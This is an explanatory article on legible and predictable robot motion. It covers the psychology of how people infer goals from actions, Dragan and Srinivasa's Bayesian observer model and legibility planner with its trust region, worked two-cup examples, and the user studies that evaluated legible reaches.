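# Legible and Predictable Robot Behavior as a Substitute for Human Modeling of the AI

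## Why would a robot make its behavior easy to read?

Legible robot motion lets a person watching a robot work out early what it is about to do. It is studied in human–robot interaction, the part of robotics that deals with machines sharing a room or a task with people. The research draws heavily on psychologists' work on how people read one another's actions. People usually cope with a complicated machine by learning how it works. A robot might spare them much of that learning if it considers what onlookers will conclude from its movements when it plans them.

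Suppose a person and a robot arm are filling tea orders together. The robot can reach two cups, each for a different order, and the person has to fetch the ingredients for whichever cup it picks up. Until they know which cup that is, they can either wait or guess and risk fetching the wrong ingredients.

A person can tell what a robot is reaching for in three ways. They can study the robot until they can predict from the first few centimeters of a reach where the hand will end up. The two can talk, through speech or a screen. Or the robot can reach in a way that makes its target clear from the movement itself. Studying the robot takes time, and the person has to repeat some of that work with the next robot. Talking works when the robot has a way to do it, but in her 2015 Carnegie Mellon University doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan points out that motion is sometimes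 a robot's only way to communicate, as with an industrial arm. People constantly read each other's movements this way. When two people clear a table and one reaches for the empty water bottle, the other is already going for the plate next to it.

Plain movement results in *one-sided modeling*, in which the robot reasons about the person's inferences and the person does not need to reason deeply about the robot. The person is the *observer*, who watches the robot and infers what it is doing. The *goal* is the end state the robot is moving toward, here a hand closed around one particular cup.

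Most robot motion is *functional*, which means that a planner computes it only to reach the goal and avoid collisions, without accounting for observers. This is enough for a robot vacuuming an empty house. A direct reach and a long detour around the teapot are equally functional if neither hits anything, but a person waiting to fetch the right tin may learn very little from the detour. In a study in Dragan's thesis, people and a robot worked together better when the robot's motion took the people into account.

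### Legible and predictable

A robot can take the observer into account in two distinct ways, by making its behavior legible or by making it predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call motion legible when an observer can quickly and confidently infer the correct goal from the behavior seen so far. Behavior is predictable to the extent that it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

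Their analogy is handwriting. People write carefully in a note to someone else, but in a diary they fall back on habit and write with as little effort as possible. A friend who opened the diary would expect the usual scrawl and be surprised to find careful handwriting. The scrawl is therefore more predictable, even though the careful handwriting is more legible.

Predictable and legible motion also differ when a robot hand reaches for a green object with a red one beside it. The predictable motion goes straight to the green object, as anyone who knew the target would expect. But for a good part of the way, this path looks much like the start of a path to the red object, so an observer cannot tell which one the hand is reaching for. The legible motion first bends away from the red object, which makes the target clear almost at once, though an observer who already knew the target would find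 the bend a little odd.

Before 2013, roboticists often assumed that motion people expected would also be legible. Dragan and Srinivasa describe several earlier approaches. Beetz and colleagues (2010) tried to make motion readable by making it more predictable, for instance by having robots learn from human demonstrations. Alami and colleagues (2006) and Mainprice and colleagues (2010) worked on keeping the robot's movement visible to the person. In 2011, Takayama and colleagues, and separately Gielniak and Thomaz, borrowed animation principles such as anticipation. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch (2013) defined "legible" to mean both expressing intent and matching expectations.

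The assumption that expected motion also conveys the robot's goal holds when only one goal is available, such as a single cup on the counter. It fails when several goals fit what the observer has seen, which is when the observer most needs help. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) centered their argument on this problem in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. They wrote that the two properties are different in kind and often contradict each other, because they rest on inferences that run in opposite directions. A planner that aims for expected motion therefore cannot be relied on to convey the goal.

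### How people read actions

The two directions come from psychology. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, illustrate them with a friend in a kitchen. You watch the friend for a moment, conclude that they are making coffee, and expect a cup of coffee to result, which is an *action-to-goal* inference. You then expect the friend to fetch water, heat it and put coffee into some container, which is a *goal-to-action* inference. People switch back and forth between the two. If you expect the friend to put instant coffee into the cup but they reach for the tea bags, you revise the goal to tea. Legible motion helps an observer infer the goal from the action, while predictable motion matches what the observer expects once they have a goal in mind.

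Neither inference has a single answer. A friend pouring water from a bottle into a cup might be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup or measuring the water, and an observer can't tell which from the pouring alone. Knowing that somebody wants coffee doesn't settle what they will do either, since they could begin by planting a coffee bush. Csibra and Gergely call both *inverse problems*, meaning that the evidence allows many answers and only some further assumption can narrow them down.

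An observer might infer an action's goal by assuming that the action will have the same effect as last time, but this doesn't help with an action they have never seen. They might instead assume that the actor resembles them and ask what they would be trying to do if they moved that way. This works well between people but badly for a robot arm that bends where a human arm does not. Csibra and Gergely propose that in such cases people assume efficiency. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) states this as the *principle of rational action*, under which a goal explains an action if, and only if, the observer sees that action as the most justifiable one toward the goal that reality allows. Put less formally, the observer assumes that the actor is taking a sensible route and asks where it would lead.

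The evidence comes from studies of infants. In one experiment, infants repeatedly watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. In some trials the small circle still jumped, and in others it took the straight path that was now open. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. Longer looking usually means that something has violated an expectation, so the infants seem to have expected the circle to take the shorter path once it could. Csibra and Gergely's 2007 review cites similar findings for hands, puppets and robots, and for shapes that gave no sign of being alive.

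The infant experiments matter for robots because nine-month-olds anticipated a circle's movement across a screen without knowing what made it move. On Csibra and Gergely's account, an infant needs only the action, the end state and the obstacles to do this, and does not have to attribute beliefs or desires to the circle. They offer this as a hypothesis and admit that their experiments cannot rule out that the infants did attribute a desire to it. The relevance to robots does not depend much on which explanation is right.

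### How people make themselves readable

People also adjust their behavior so that others can read it more easily. Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues (2011), in *Making oneself predictable*, had pairs of people press keys in a two-choice reaction task. In two experiments the partners tried to press at the same moment, and in a third they tried to press in close succession. In all three, people's timing varied less than when they did the same task alone, and the less it varied, the better the pair coordinated. This link did not appear when two people sat side by side doing independent tasks.

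Two further studies used a richer task in which each partner moved a mouse cursor from a "spaceship" on their own screen to a "planet" at the center of the two screens, and both tried to arrive together. In one condition, a black board hid the partner and the partner's screen. *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability* (Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues, 2013) tested 24 students this way. When the board blocked their view, they moved faster and with steadier timing than when they could see each other, and they arrived just as closely together. The researchers then shuffled the order of one partner's trials and recalculated the gaps between arrivals. Shuffling hurt coordination more in the visible condition, so with the board up, people relied less on following their partner from trial to trial and more on being regular.

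In *The role of shared visual information for joint action coordination*, Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2016) tested 16 pairs of adults on the task and also measured the shape of their movements. The table gives the averages, including those from blocks that each person did alone before and after the joint blocks.

| Measure (Vesper and colleagues, 2016) | Partner hidden | Partner visible | Alone, before | Alone, after |
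|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the target (ms) | 603.1 | 659.4 | 704.7 | 576.1 |
| Variability of that time (ms) | 108.4 | 124.8 | 152.3 | 110.5 |
| Deviation from the straight path (cm²) | 115.0 | 125.4 | 114.7 | 119.6 |
| Gap between the partners' arrivals (ms) | 119.1 | 109.0 | n/a | n/a |

When the partners could see each other, they took wider, more curved paths, and the pairs with the widest curves arrived closest together. When the board blocked their view, pairs with steadier timing coordinated better. The gap between arrivals was not significantly different in the two conditions, so both methods seem to work about equally well.

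The timing result deserves some caution because people working alone at the end of the session were about as steady (110.5 ms) as people working with a hidden partner (108.4 ms). This suggests that practice accounts for much of the improvement over the first solo block. Vesper and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond that steadier pairs coordinated better, a link that appeared in the earlier work only when people meant to coordinate. Their response is fair, though it rests on a correlation across 16 pairs. Practice cannot easily explain the difference between the hidden and visible conditions, because half the pairs did them in the opposite order. The wider curves are also harder to attribute to practice, since the average with a visible partner was above both solo averages.

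In the roboticists' terms, people behind the board made themselves predictable, while people in view of each other were closer to legible, because they gave up the most efficient path to tell their partner something. "Legible" fits only loosely, since both partners already knew the target and the curved movements could only show *when* a person would arrive. Two studies that Vesper and colleagues summarize are closer to the tea counter example. Sacheli and colleagues (2013) asked two people to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment, either at its narrow top or at its wide base, and told only one of them which. That person informed the other by exaggerating grip size, speed and the amplitude of the movement. Vesper and Richardson (2014) found that people who knew the next target in a tapping sequence also exaggerated their movements for a partner who did not.

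*The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action* reports two experiments on how a partner's predictability affects response speed. In the first, one person pressed a button and a second person had to respond as fast as possible. When the two were cooperating, the first person's timing was much more predictable and the responses were faster than when the first person was trying to slow the second down. In the second experiment, a schematic hand replaced the first person, and predictable timing had a similar effect on response speed, so the benefit did not depend on subtle cues from a living partner.

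There is less evidence that people make the *content* of what they do more predictable. In *Making oneself predictable in linguistic interactions*, speakers who took turns with a partner began their turns after less variable delays than people working alone. But when 55 other participants tried to guess the final word of the speakers' definitions, the joint definitions were, if anything, harder to predict, although differences in task difficulty probably confounded that comparison.

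### Two versions of the substitution claim

If a robot's behavior leads people to the right conclusion, perhaps they no longer need to understand the robot. This substitution claim has a strong form and a weak form, which are easy to confuse. In the strong form, the observer needs no model of the robot at all, because the behavior conveys everything the observer needs to know. In the weak form, the observer needs only a simple, ordinary model, roughly that the robot has a goal and will pursue it sensibly.

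The psychological evidence favors the weak form. The infants saw the jumping circle as more than a moving shape only because they already expected efficient action. Vesper and colleagues (2013) write that a person working with a partner may need to represent only their own part of the task, that somebody will take care of the rest, and the goal that the two parts together achieve. This is still a model of another agent, though a very simple one. The people in those experiments also had an advantage over someone beside a robot, because their partner was another human with the same mouse and the same instructions.

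The strong form has a problem that Csibra and Gergely raise themselves. Reasoning from efficiency gives wrong answers when the observer knows too little about the actor's constraints. Suppose the tea robot's elbow folds less far than a human elbow, so the hand's efficient path to the right-hand cup swings out to the left. An observer who imagines a human elbow will think the robot is reaching for the left-hand cup and will fetch the wrong tin.

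One remedy is to teach the observer about the elbow. The one-sided remedy is for the robot to look for another path, one that makes the right-hand cup look like the goal even to someone who is mistaken about elbows. Such a path may not exist, and if it does, the robot can find it only with an *observer model*, a model of how a person infers goals from its actions. No single model will suit everybody. Dragan reports that in her team's tests of HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, different people expected it to move in different ways.

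## How does a robot calculate what an observer will infer?

Before the tea robot can choose a clear reach, it has to estimate what its partner would infer from each possible reach. Dragan and Srinivasa give it a way to do this by expressing the principle of rational action, the observer's assumption that the robot moves efficiently, in mathematical form. The robot can then simulate the observer's reasoning about paths it has not yet taken.

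### Putting a number on what people expect

The model starts from the *cost function* C, which assigns each path a number for the effort that the observer expects the robot to keep low. If observers expect a hand to move straight to its target, path length is a reasonable C. C measures effort as the observer sees it, so a reach that is easy on the motors still has a high C if it looks roundabout. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest C.

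A reach one centimeter longer than the shortest would surprise nobody, so the model has to give less efficient paths some probability too. In her thesis, Dragan does this with the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose all we know about the observer is the average cost they expect the robot's paths to have. Many probability distributions over paths have that average, and the principle selects the most spread-out one, since any other would build in an assumption that nobody has justified. In this distribution, the probability of a path $\xi$ is proportional to $\exp(-\lambda C[\xi])$, where $\lambda$ is larger when the observer expects the robot to be more efficient. Dragan folds $\lambda$ into C and uses what remains as a score for predictability:

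$$\text{Predictability}[\xi]=\exp(-C[\xi])$$

Paths therefore become exponentially less likely as their cost rises. Each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7, so if C is path length, a path of 7 units is about one-seventh as likely as a path of 5. Measuring the same paths in centimeters instead of meters, without adjusting $\lambda$, makes the modeled observer treat even small detours as extremely unlikely.

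### From a path to a goal

For legibility the robot needs the probability of each goal given the path so far, which it can get from the path probabilities with Bayes' rule. If the hand has moved from its start S to its current position Q, then

$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})\;\propto\;P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)\,P(G)$$

The last term, $P(G)$, is the *prior*, which is how likely the person thought each goal was before the hand moved. Dragan and Srinivasa usually set the priors equal, though an earlier step in the task could make one cup more likely.

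The other term asks how likely this opening stretch would be if the robot were heading for G. The model answers with a share: of all the probability spread over paths from S to G, how much belongs to paths that begin this way? Because the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its parts, the share is

$$P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)=\frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}])\int \exp(-C[\xi_{Q\to G}])}{\int \exp(-C[\xi_{S\to G}])}$$

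The top integral runs over every path from the hand's current position to the goal, and the bottom one over every path from the start to the goal. A computer can calculate both integrals for a point moving on a flat surface, but doing so for an arm with seven joints takes too much computation.

*Laplace's method* avoids this problem by approximating each integral from its lowest-cost path. A path's weight falls exponentially with its cost, so most of the total comes from the lowest-cost path and its close neighbors. Near that path, the cost rises roughly like a parabola. With a parabola in the exponent, the integral has a known value, which is $\exp(-C)$ for the lowest-cost path times a factor that depends on how steeply the cost rises around it. If C is quadratic, that factor is constant and drops out of the comparison between goals.

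Write $V_G(Q)$ for the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G. The probability of each goal, given the path so far, is then

$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})=\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\,P(G)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. This is the *posterior*, the observer's estimate after seeing some of the movement.

For each goal, the formula compares the cost of the robot's path so far plus the best route from there to the goal with the cost of going directly to the goal from the start. The bigger the gap, the less likely the goal. Baker and colleagues proposed this kind of inference in 2009, under the name *inverse planning*, to explain how people understand one another's actions.

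Calculating the posterior requires very little information about the robot. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), which applies the idea to a robot moving among pedestrians, the inference uses only a list of candidate intents and the cost of the observed path. The robot's joints, motors and software enter the calculation only so far as they shape what people expect.

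### Two cups

Put the robot's hand at (0, 0), the right-hand cup at (3, 4) and the left-hand cup at (−3, 4). Both cups are 5 units away, and the person has no reason to expect one over the other. Let C be path length, so that $V_G(Q)$ is the straight-line distance from the hand to the cup. The cost of the path so far is the same for both cups and cancels out, as does the distance from the start. What remains is

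$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(d_{\text{right}}-d_{\text{left}})}$$

where $d$ is the hand's current distance from each cup. Path length isn't quadratic, so Laplace's method is a rougher approximation here than it would be for a quadratic cost, but the arithmetic is easy to follow.

Suppose the robot wants the right-hand cup and moves straight toward it. After 1 unit the hand is at (0.6, 0.8), which is 4 units from the right-hand cup and 4.82 from the left-hand one. The formula gives a probability of 0.69 for the right-hand cup.

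Suppose instead that the hand begins by moving 1 unit sideways, to (1, 0). It has made less progress toward the right-hand cup, which is 4.47 units away, but it has moved away from the left-hand cup, which is now 5.66 units away. The probability of the right-hand cup is 0.77. If the hand then goes straight to the cup, the whole path is 5.47 units long instead of 5.

The next table extends the comparison. In each row, the sideways path runs along the counter for the distance shown and then goes straight to the cup.

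| Distance traveled so far | P(right), straight path | P(right), sideways path | Full length of the sideways path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 6.12 |
| 3 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 7.00 |

One unit of sideways movement makes the path 9% longer, and at that point the person is 7 percentage points more confident than they would have been with the straight path. Three units make the path 40% longer, but the person is then less than 1 point more confident, because by then the straight path would also have made them nearly certain.

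### Scoring a whole motion

The posterior describes one moment, while a planner has to compare entire motions. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score averages the probability of the robot's actual goal, $G^*$, over the whole path, giving more weight to early moments:

$$\text{Legibility}[\xi]=\frac{\int P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

Here $\xi(t)$ is the hand's position at time $t$. A common choice for the weight is $f(t)=T-t$, where $T$ is the duration of the motion. This weight falls steadily from its maximum at the start to zero when the hand reaches the cup, by which point its goal is obvious to any observer.

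At constant speed, the straight path in the two-cup example scores about 0.77. If the robot first moves 1 unit sideways, the score rises to 0.81, and if it first moves 3 units sideways, the score rises to 0.85. The first increase of 0.04 requires about half a unit of extra path, and the second requires another unit and a half.

The widest path still scores highest, despite its small lead after 3 units, partly because the score averages over each path's own duration. The widest path has a long final stretch during which the person is already almost certain, which raises its average. For the same reason, a robot that performed the same motion at half the speed would get exactly the same score, even though its partner would wait twice as long to find out which tin to fetch.

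On a real robot arm, the differences in score between motions can be small. Dragan and Srinivasa compared two reaches by the robot HERB, one direct and one that swung wide of the object it was not reaching for. The direct reach scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, and the wide reach scored 0.42 and 0.67. The wide reach was therefore 0.12 lower in predictability and only 0.04 higher in legibility, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

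The score is also useful for robot motion that isn't meant to be legible. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses it as one of seven features of a robot's motion to predict when a person will correct the robot by hand.

### Why the robot exaggerates

Evaluating a path is easier than finding a good one, because there are infinitely many paths to try. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) search for a good path by *gradient ascent*, which means improving a path through many small changes. The planner represents the path as a series of points and starts with the most predictable path. It calculates which direction to move each point to raise the legibility score fastest, moves them all slightly, and repeats. A penalty on large or jerky changes spreads each adjustment along the path, so the motion stays smooth.

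With two goals, the direction of the nudge at each point comes from a short formula:

$$\nabla P(\text{right})=P(\text{right})\,P(\text{left})\,\bigl(\nabla V_{\text{left}}-\nabla V_{\text{right}}\bigr)$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which a quantity increases fastest. The part in brackets therefore combines a push away from the left-hand cup with a pull toward the right-hand one. At the start of the two-cup example, the push is (0.6, −0.8) and the pull is (0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (1.2, 0), which points directly sideways. The forward and backward parts cancel because moving forward brings the hand equally closer to both cups, which doesn't help the observer infer which one the robot is reaching for.

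The robot exaggerates its motion by swinging wide because, when its hand is the same distance from both cups, only sideways movement shows an observer which one it is reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that exaggeration is one of the twelve classic principles of Disney animation, and that here it emerges from the optimization without anyone having programmed it.

The formula also explains why the effect fades. The factor $P(\text{right})\,P(\text{left})$ is 0.25 when the observer has no idea which cup the robot is reaching for. After 3 units on the straight path, it has dropped to about 0.04 and the time weight has also shrunk, so little is left to push the later part of the path off course.

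Robots can now find legible motion by methods other than gradient ascent. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a shift from hand-designed cost functions toward systems that learn legible motion from data, including by reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through trial and reward. Learning removes much of the manual tuning, but the system still needs a way to predict what observers will infer, whether from a formula like the one above or a model trained on people's guesses.

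### When the robot exaggerates too much

Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that their optimizer sometimes refused to settle. In their examples they use a different cost function, the squared velocity of the hand added up over the motion:

$$C[\xi]=\frac{1}{2}\int \lVert \dot{\xi}(t)\rVert^2\,dt$$

A straight line at constant speed minimizes the cost function, and people expect a simple dot to move this way. The function is also quadratic, so Laplace's method works well and $V_G$ has an exact formula that a computer can evaluate quickly.

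The trouble is that distance now counts squared. If the rest of the motion takes one unit of time, the cheapest way to reach a cup costs half the squared distance to it. For a hand at $(x, 0)$ in the two-cup example, the left-hand cup is then more expensive than the right-hand one by

$$\tfrac12\left[(x+3)^2+4^2\right]-\tfrac12\left[(x-3)^2+4^2\right]=6x$$

If cost is path length, the gap can never exceed 6, the distance between the cups, so the probability of the right-hand cup cannot rise above 0.9975. With squared velocity, every further unit to the right adds 6 to the gap, however far the hand has already gone, and the probability approaches 1. Each extra unit raises the probability by less than the last, but the gradient reaches zero only at infinity. An optimizer that maximizes only legibility can therefore make the path arbitrarily wide and strange.

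No person would become more and more certain about the cup while the robot's hand moved off across the room. The observer model makes this error because it assumes that the robot must be heading for one of the listed goals. The cost of the path so far cancels out of the comparison because it counts equally against every goal. However wasteful the motion has been, the model divides all the probability between the two cups and gives most of it to whichever cup the hand's current position favors.

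Real observers can reject the list and decide that the robot has malfunctioned or is doing something unrelated to the cups. Dragan calls this the "something else" hypothesis.

We can add a third option, "something else", to the two-cup example, with C as path length again. Each cup gets a weight of $\exp(-\text{extra length})$, where the extra length is how much longer the path so far has made the trip to that cup. "Something else" gets a fixed weight of 0.05, chosen only for illustration. After 1 unit, the sideways path still gives the right-hand cup a higher probability than the straight path does, 0.72 against 0.67. After 3 units, the sideways path does worse, with 0.71 against 0.91. An observer of the sideways path then gives "something else" a probability of 0.26, because neither cup explains the motion well.

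Putting "something else" into the planner would require knowing how readily each observer gives up on the listed goals. Dragan and Srinivasa take a simpler route and limit how unpredictable the whole path may become:

$$C[\xi]\le \beta$$

They call the set of paths that satisfy this limit the *trust region*, because they trust the observer model only inside it. If cost is path length and the limit is 5.5, the tea robot can go 1 unit sideways but not 2. Limiting the cost of the whole path also limits the cost of every part of it, and so limits how much probability "something else" can gain along the way. The trust region keeps the robot away from the paths where the observer model is most likely to be wrong, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. The right value of β has to come from tests with people.

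The limit amounts to a penalty on cost. While the path is well inside the trust region, the optimizer follows the legibility gradient as before. When the path reaches the boundary, the optimizer behaves as though it were maximizing

$$\text{Legibility}[\xi]-\lambda C[\xi]$$

where $\lambda$ is now the price of one unit of cost. (It is a different quantity from the $\lambda$ in the maximum-entropy derivation.) In practice, each update removes the part of the nudge that would raise the cost and corrects any overshoot past β. The planner can then go on changing the shape of the path, but it has to pay for new exaggeration in one place by saving effort in another.

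With a penalty of 0.05 per unit of length, the net scores in the two-cup example are 0.52 for the straight path, 0.54 for the path that goes 1 unit sideways, and 0.50 for the path that goes 3 units sideways, so the 1-unit bend is best. With a penalty of 0.1 the straight path would be best, and with 0.01 the widest would be. Setting a limit and setting a penalty are therefore two ways of making the same choice, although they match only locally when the score has several peaks.

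More recent planners also let a designer choose how much the robot exaggerates its motion. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) criticizes an earlier method for producing only the most legible path. It controls how strongly the motion expresses the robot's goal by using a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path step by step.

### How the scene changes the path

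The best amount of exaggeration depends on the other objects on the counter. If the cups stand closer together, at (1.4, 4.8) and (−1.4, 4.8), each is still 5 units from the hand, but after 3 units on the straight path the probability of the right-hand cup is only 0.72, compared with 0.955 in the original scene. The person stays unsure for longer, so the robot can gain more by swinging wide. Swinging wide also adds more distance, since going 1 unit sideways first now makes the path 5.82 units long instead of 5.47.

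A planner that ignores spacing will exaggerate too much in some scenes and too little in others. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) raises this objection to Legibility Diffuser, a system that learns legible motion from demonstrations. The system does not account for the scene's ambiguity, and someone has to set the strength of its legible style by hand.

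The observer's inference also depends on the size of the scene. If every distance in the original example were halved, the probability the observer assigns to the right-hand cup after one-fifth of the straight path would fall from 0.69 to 0.60. Starting toward the wrong cup adds little distance when everything is close together, so the observer cannot rule out the other cup as easily. The robot therefore needs to exaggerate short reaches more, relative to their length.

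People expect a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, and Dragan and Srinivasa include this expectation by adding a term to C that penalizes passing close to one. The most predictable path then stays well away from the obstacle. The legible path can pass much closer to it, if moving in that direction helps the observer tell the robot's goal from the alternative. Legible motion steers the hand away from the other object because the observer might mistake that object for the goal. This isn't a form of caution, since the hand will swing toward a wall if there is one on the other side.

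The time weight $f(t)$ determines where the path bends. If the weight drops off quickly, the path bends sharply near the start, and in the extreme case the robot signals in the first instant and then proceeds normally. A more even weight spreads the exaggeration over more of the path. The designer has to decide how urgently the partner needs the information, which depends on the task and can't be worked out from C.

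The optimizer may still miss the best path. It improves a path through small changes, so it can get stuck at a *local optimum*, where every small change makes the score worse although a very different path would do better. For example, a path that starts out passing to the left of a teapot may never become one that passes to the right, because every path in between would go through the teapot. Local optima are also possible without obstacles. Dragan and Srinivasa found that different starting paths led to different results, and that the most predictable path was not always the best one to start from.

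Obstacles also make $V_G$ hard to calculate. With squared velocity and an empty counter, the optimizer runs in real time even for a seven-jointed arm. Once the arm has to avoid obstacles, no exact formula gives the optimal remaining path, and the planner must approximate it for every candidate goal. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest a crude approximation might be good enough, since an error in $V_G$ matters only if it changes which motion looks most legible.

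In some scenes, exaggeration cannot help. Add a third cup at (0, 5), between the other two and also 5 units from the hand, and suppose the robot is reaching for it. Each cup starts with a probability of one-third. If the hand moves 1 unit straight ahead, the middle cup's probability rises to 0.39. If it moves 1 unit to the right instead, the middle cup's probability drops to 0.29 and the right-hand cup's rises to 0.54. Moving left has the same effect in favor of the left-hand cup. Because moving away from one outer cup brings the hand closer to the other, the most legible path to the middle cup is also the most predictable one, and the observer has to wait longer to be sure. The robot could do better only with another kind of signal, which the observer would have to recognize as one.

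## Do people recognize a robot's goal sooner from legible motion?

People watching a robot usually recognize its goal sooner when it moves legibly. The benefit was small in the first experiment to test this and larger in a later one with a simple moving dot. The size of the benefit is harder to estimate for other robots, partly because researchers measure legibility in different ways.

### The first test

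Dragan and Srinivasa made videos of three characters reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The characters were a dot on a screen (the "point robot"), the robot HERB, and a human. Each character reached for the same object along two paths, one scoring higher on the predictability formula and the other on the legibility formula.

The researchers tried to make the two reaches differ only in their path. They kept HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements the same in both, cropped out the human's head so that viewers could not guess the target from the eyes, and slowed all the videos down. They recruited 432 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and discarded the answers of anyone who failed an attention check, such as a question about the dot's color.

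In the legibility test, each person watched one video and was asked to stop it as soon as they knew which object the character wanted. A wrong guess scored 0, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. The mean score was 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion (p = .019, so a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the type of motion made no difference).

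The effect was small. The choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's scores (η² = .02). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random viewer of the legible reach would outscore a random viewer of the predictable reach about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the path made no difference.

In a test of predictability, other participants, who knew the goal in advance, drew the path they expected, watched both videos, and rated from 1 to 7 how well each video matched that path. The predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on average (p < .001), again with an η² of .02. This held for the dot and the human. The article gives an adjusted p-value of 0.28 for the human, but this looks like a misprint because the text describes the result as significant.

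HERB's legible reach matched people's expectations at least as well as its predictable one. When drawing the path they expected HERB to take, some people had drawn a straight line and others a curve much like the legible path. Later interviews showed that they disagreed because they had different ideas about what HERB could do.

The cost function C was therefore wrong about what people expected of HERB, yet the legible reach still seemed to help them recognize its goal. One likely reason is that moving away from an object is evidence that the robot isn't reaching for it under almost any idea of efficiency, so the robot can convey its goal without knowing exactly what path people expect. That would support one-sided modeling, but HERB is not a clear test of it because some viewers had expected the curved reach, so for them the "legible" motion was also the predictable one.

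The benefit looked weakest for the human character. Viewers of the human's legible reach were mostly right, but they waited longer before answering. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people know human movement so well that even a slightly odd reach makes them hesitate. This explanation is tentative, since the benefit did not differ significantly between the three characters.

### Testing the trust region

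The first experiment used one pair of paths per character to check whether the formulas matched people's judgments. Dragan and Srinivasa ran another experiment to test the planner, particularly its trust region. They expected legibility to rise with the cost limit β at first, then fall once the path became too strange.

The experiment used only the dot, with seven versions of its path. One was the most predictable path, labeled β = 0 for convenience, and the others had limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each person watched one video, slowed to 28 seconds, and stopped it when they knew the goal. Of the 320 people recruited, 297 gave usable answers.

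The limit significantly affected legibility (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < .001, η² = .2). Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable path, and the mean score was highest at β = 40. Above 40, scores stopped rising but did not drop significantly, even at β = 320, although a fall had been expected.

When the path was very wide, viewers tended either to stop the video near the beginning or to wait until the end, a split that the average did not show. The early swerve gave a strong hint, and viewers who did not act on it then watched the dot take a roundabout path to the goal. Because viewers chose when to stop, hardly any of them reported what they thought in the middle of the motion.

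Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up in which 90 people could not choose when to answer. Each person watched the first half of a path with β = 0, 40 or 320, guessed the goal, and rated their confidence and how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither object. A confident wrong guess lowered the path's score on the confidence measure.

Confidence differed between the paths (F(2, 84) = 3.64, p = .03) and, like the share of correct guesses, was highest at β = 40. The article gives p = 0.45 for the comparison between 40 and 320, but this is probably another misprint, because the t-value beside it, 2.43, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The difference was much larger in the "neither object" ratings, where viewers of the β = 320 path believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither object, by about 1.5 standard deviations (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001).

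This is what the "something else" hypothesis predicts. In the summary of their 2013 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa state that confidence drops significantly outside the trust region. That claim depends on the 90-person follow-up, because the main experiment showed only that extra exaggeration stopped helping.

The best limit, β = 40, is also only approximate. Each limit tested was twice the one before, so the true optimum could be well above or below 40. The number also depends on the size of the scene and on a cost function based on squared velocity, so designers could not simply reuse it for another robot.

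The two values of η² are not directly comparable, so they do not show that the effect was ten times larger in the second experiment. That experiment spread seven paths over a very wide range, which raises the share of variation that the path can explain. It also used only the dot, which people expect to move in a straight line, as the model assumes. Legible motion can have a substantial effect when the model's assumptions fit, and the first experiment gives a better idea of its effect when they fit only roughly.

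### What a stopped video measures

The stop-the-video score combines speed and accuracy, so it depends partly on how willing people are to guess. Someone who stopped the video and picked an object at random would average 2.5, according to Dragan and Srinivasa, which implies a scale from 0 to 10. Both actual averages were well above that. But someone who stopped the video immediately and picked at random would average 5, the same as someone who always stopped halfway and picked correctly. A motion that led people to guess early could therefore score fairly well even if it revealed little about the robot's goal.

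Dragan and Srinivasa point out a related fault. Scoring a wrong guess as 0 treats that person as though they would stay wrong forever, but everyone knows the goal once the hand arrives. They recalculated the results by assuming that each person had a 50% chance of being right at the start and was certain to be right at the end, and drawing straight lines from those points to the person's actual answer. On this measure, legible motion was ahead throughout the video. The correction is sensible, but much of each curve then comes from the assumption rather than from viewers' answers.

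Slowing the videos keeps differences in reaction time from obscuring the results, but it also means that the time saved in the experiment can't be taken as the time people would save beside a real robot. A viewer watching a 28-second reach has time to notice a slight bend and think about it, while a person at the tea counter may have only a moment.

The viewers' task was also unusually simple, because they knew there were exactly two possible goals and only had to watch. A coworker may not know which objects could be the robot's goal, and may be looking for something else during the informative part of the movement. Video studies can show that a motion contains information about the goal, but testing whether busy people use it requires experiments with a shared task.

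In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues had a Baxter robot reach for one of many targets, which makes a lucky guess less likely. *Through the Clutter* (2024) asked people to rank their top five guesses after each section of a reach. These rankings capture partial understanding of where the hand is going that a yes-or-no test would miss, such as when a person ranks the right object second.

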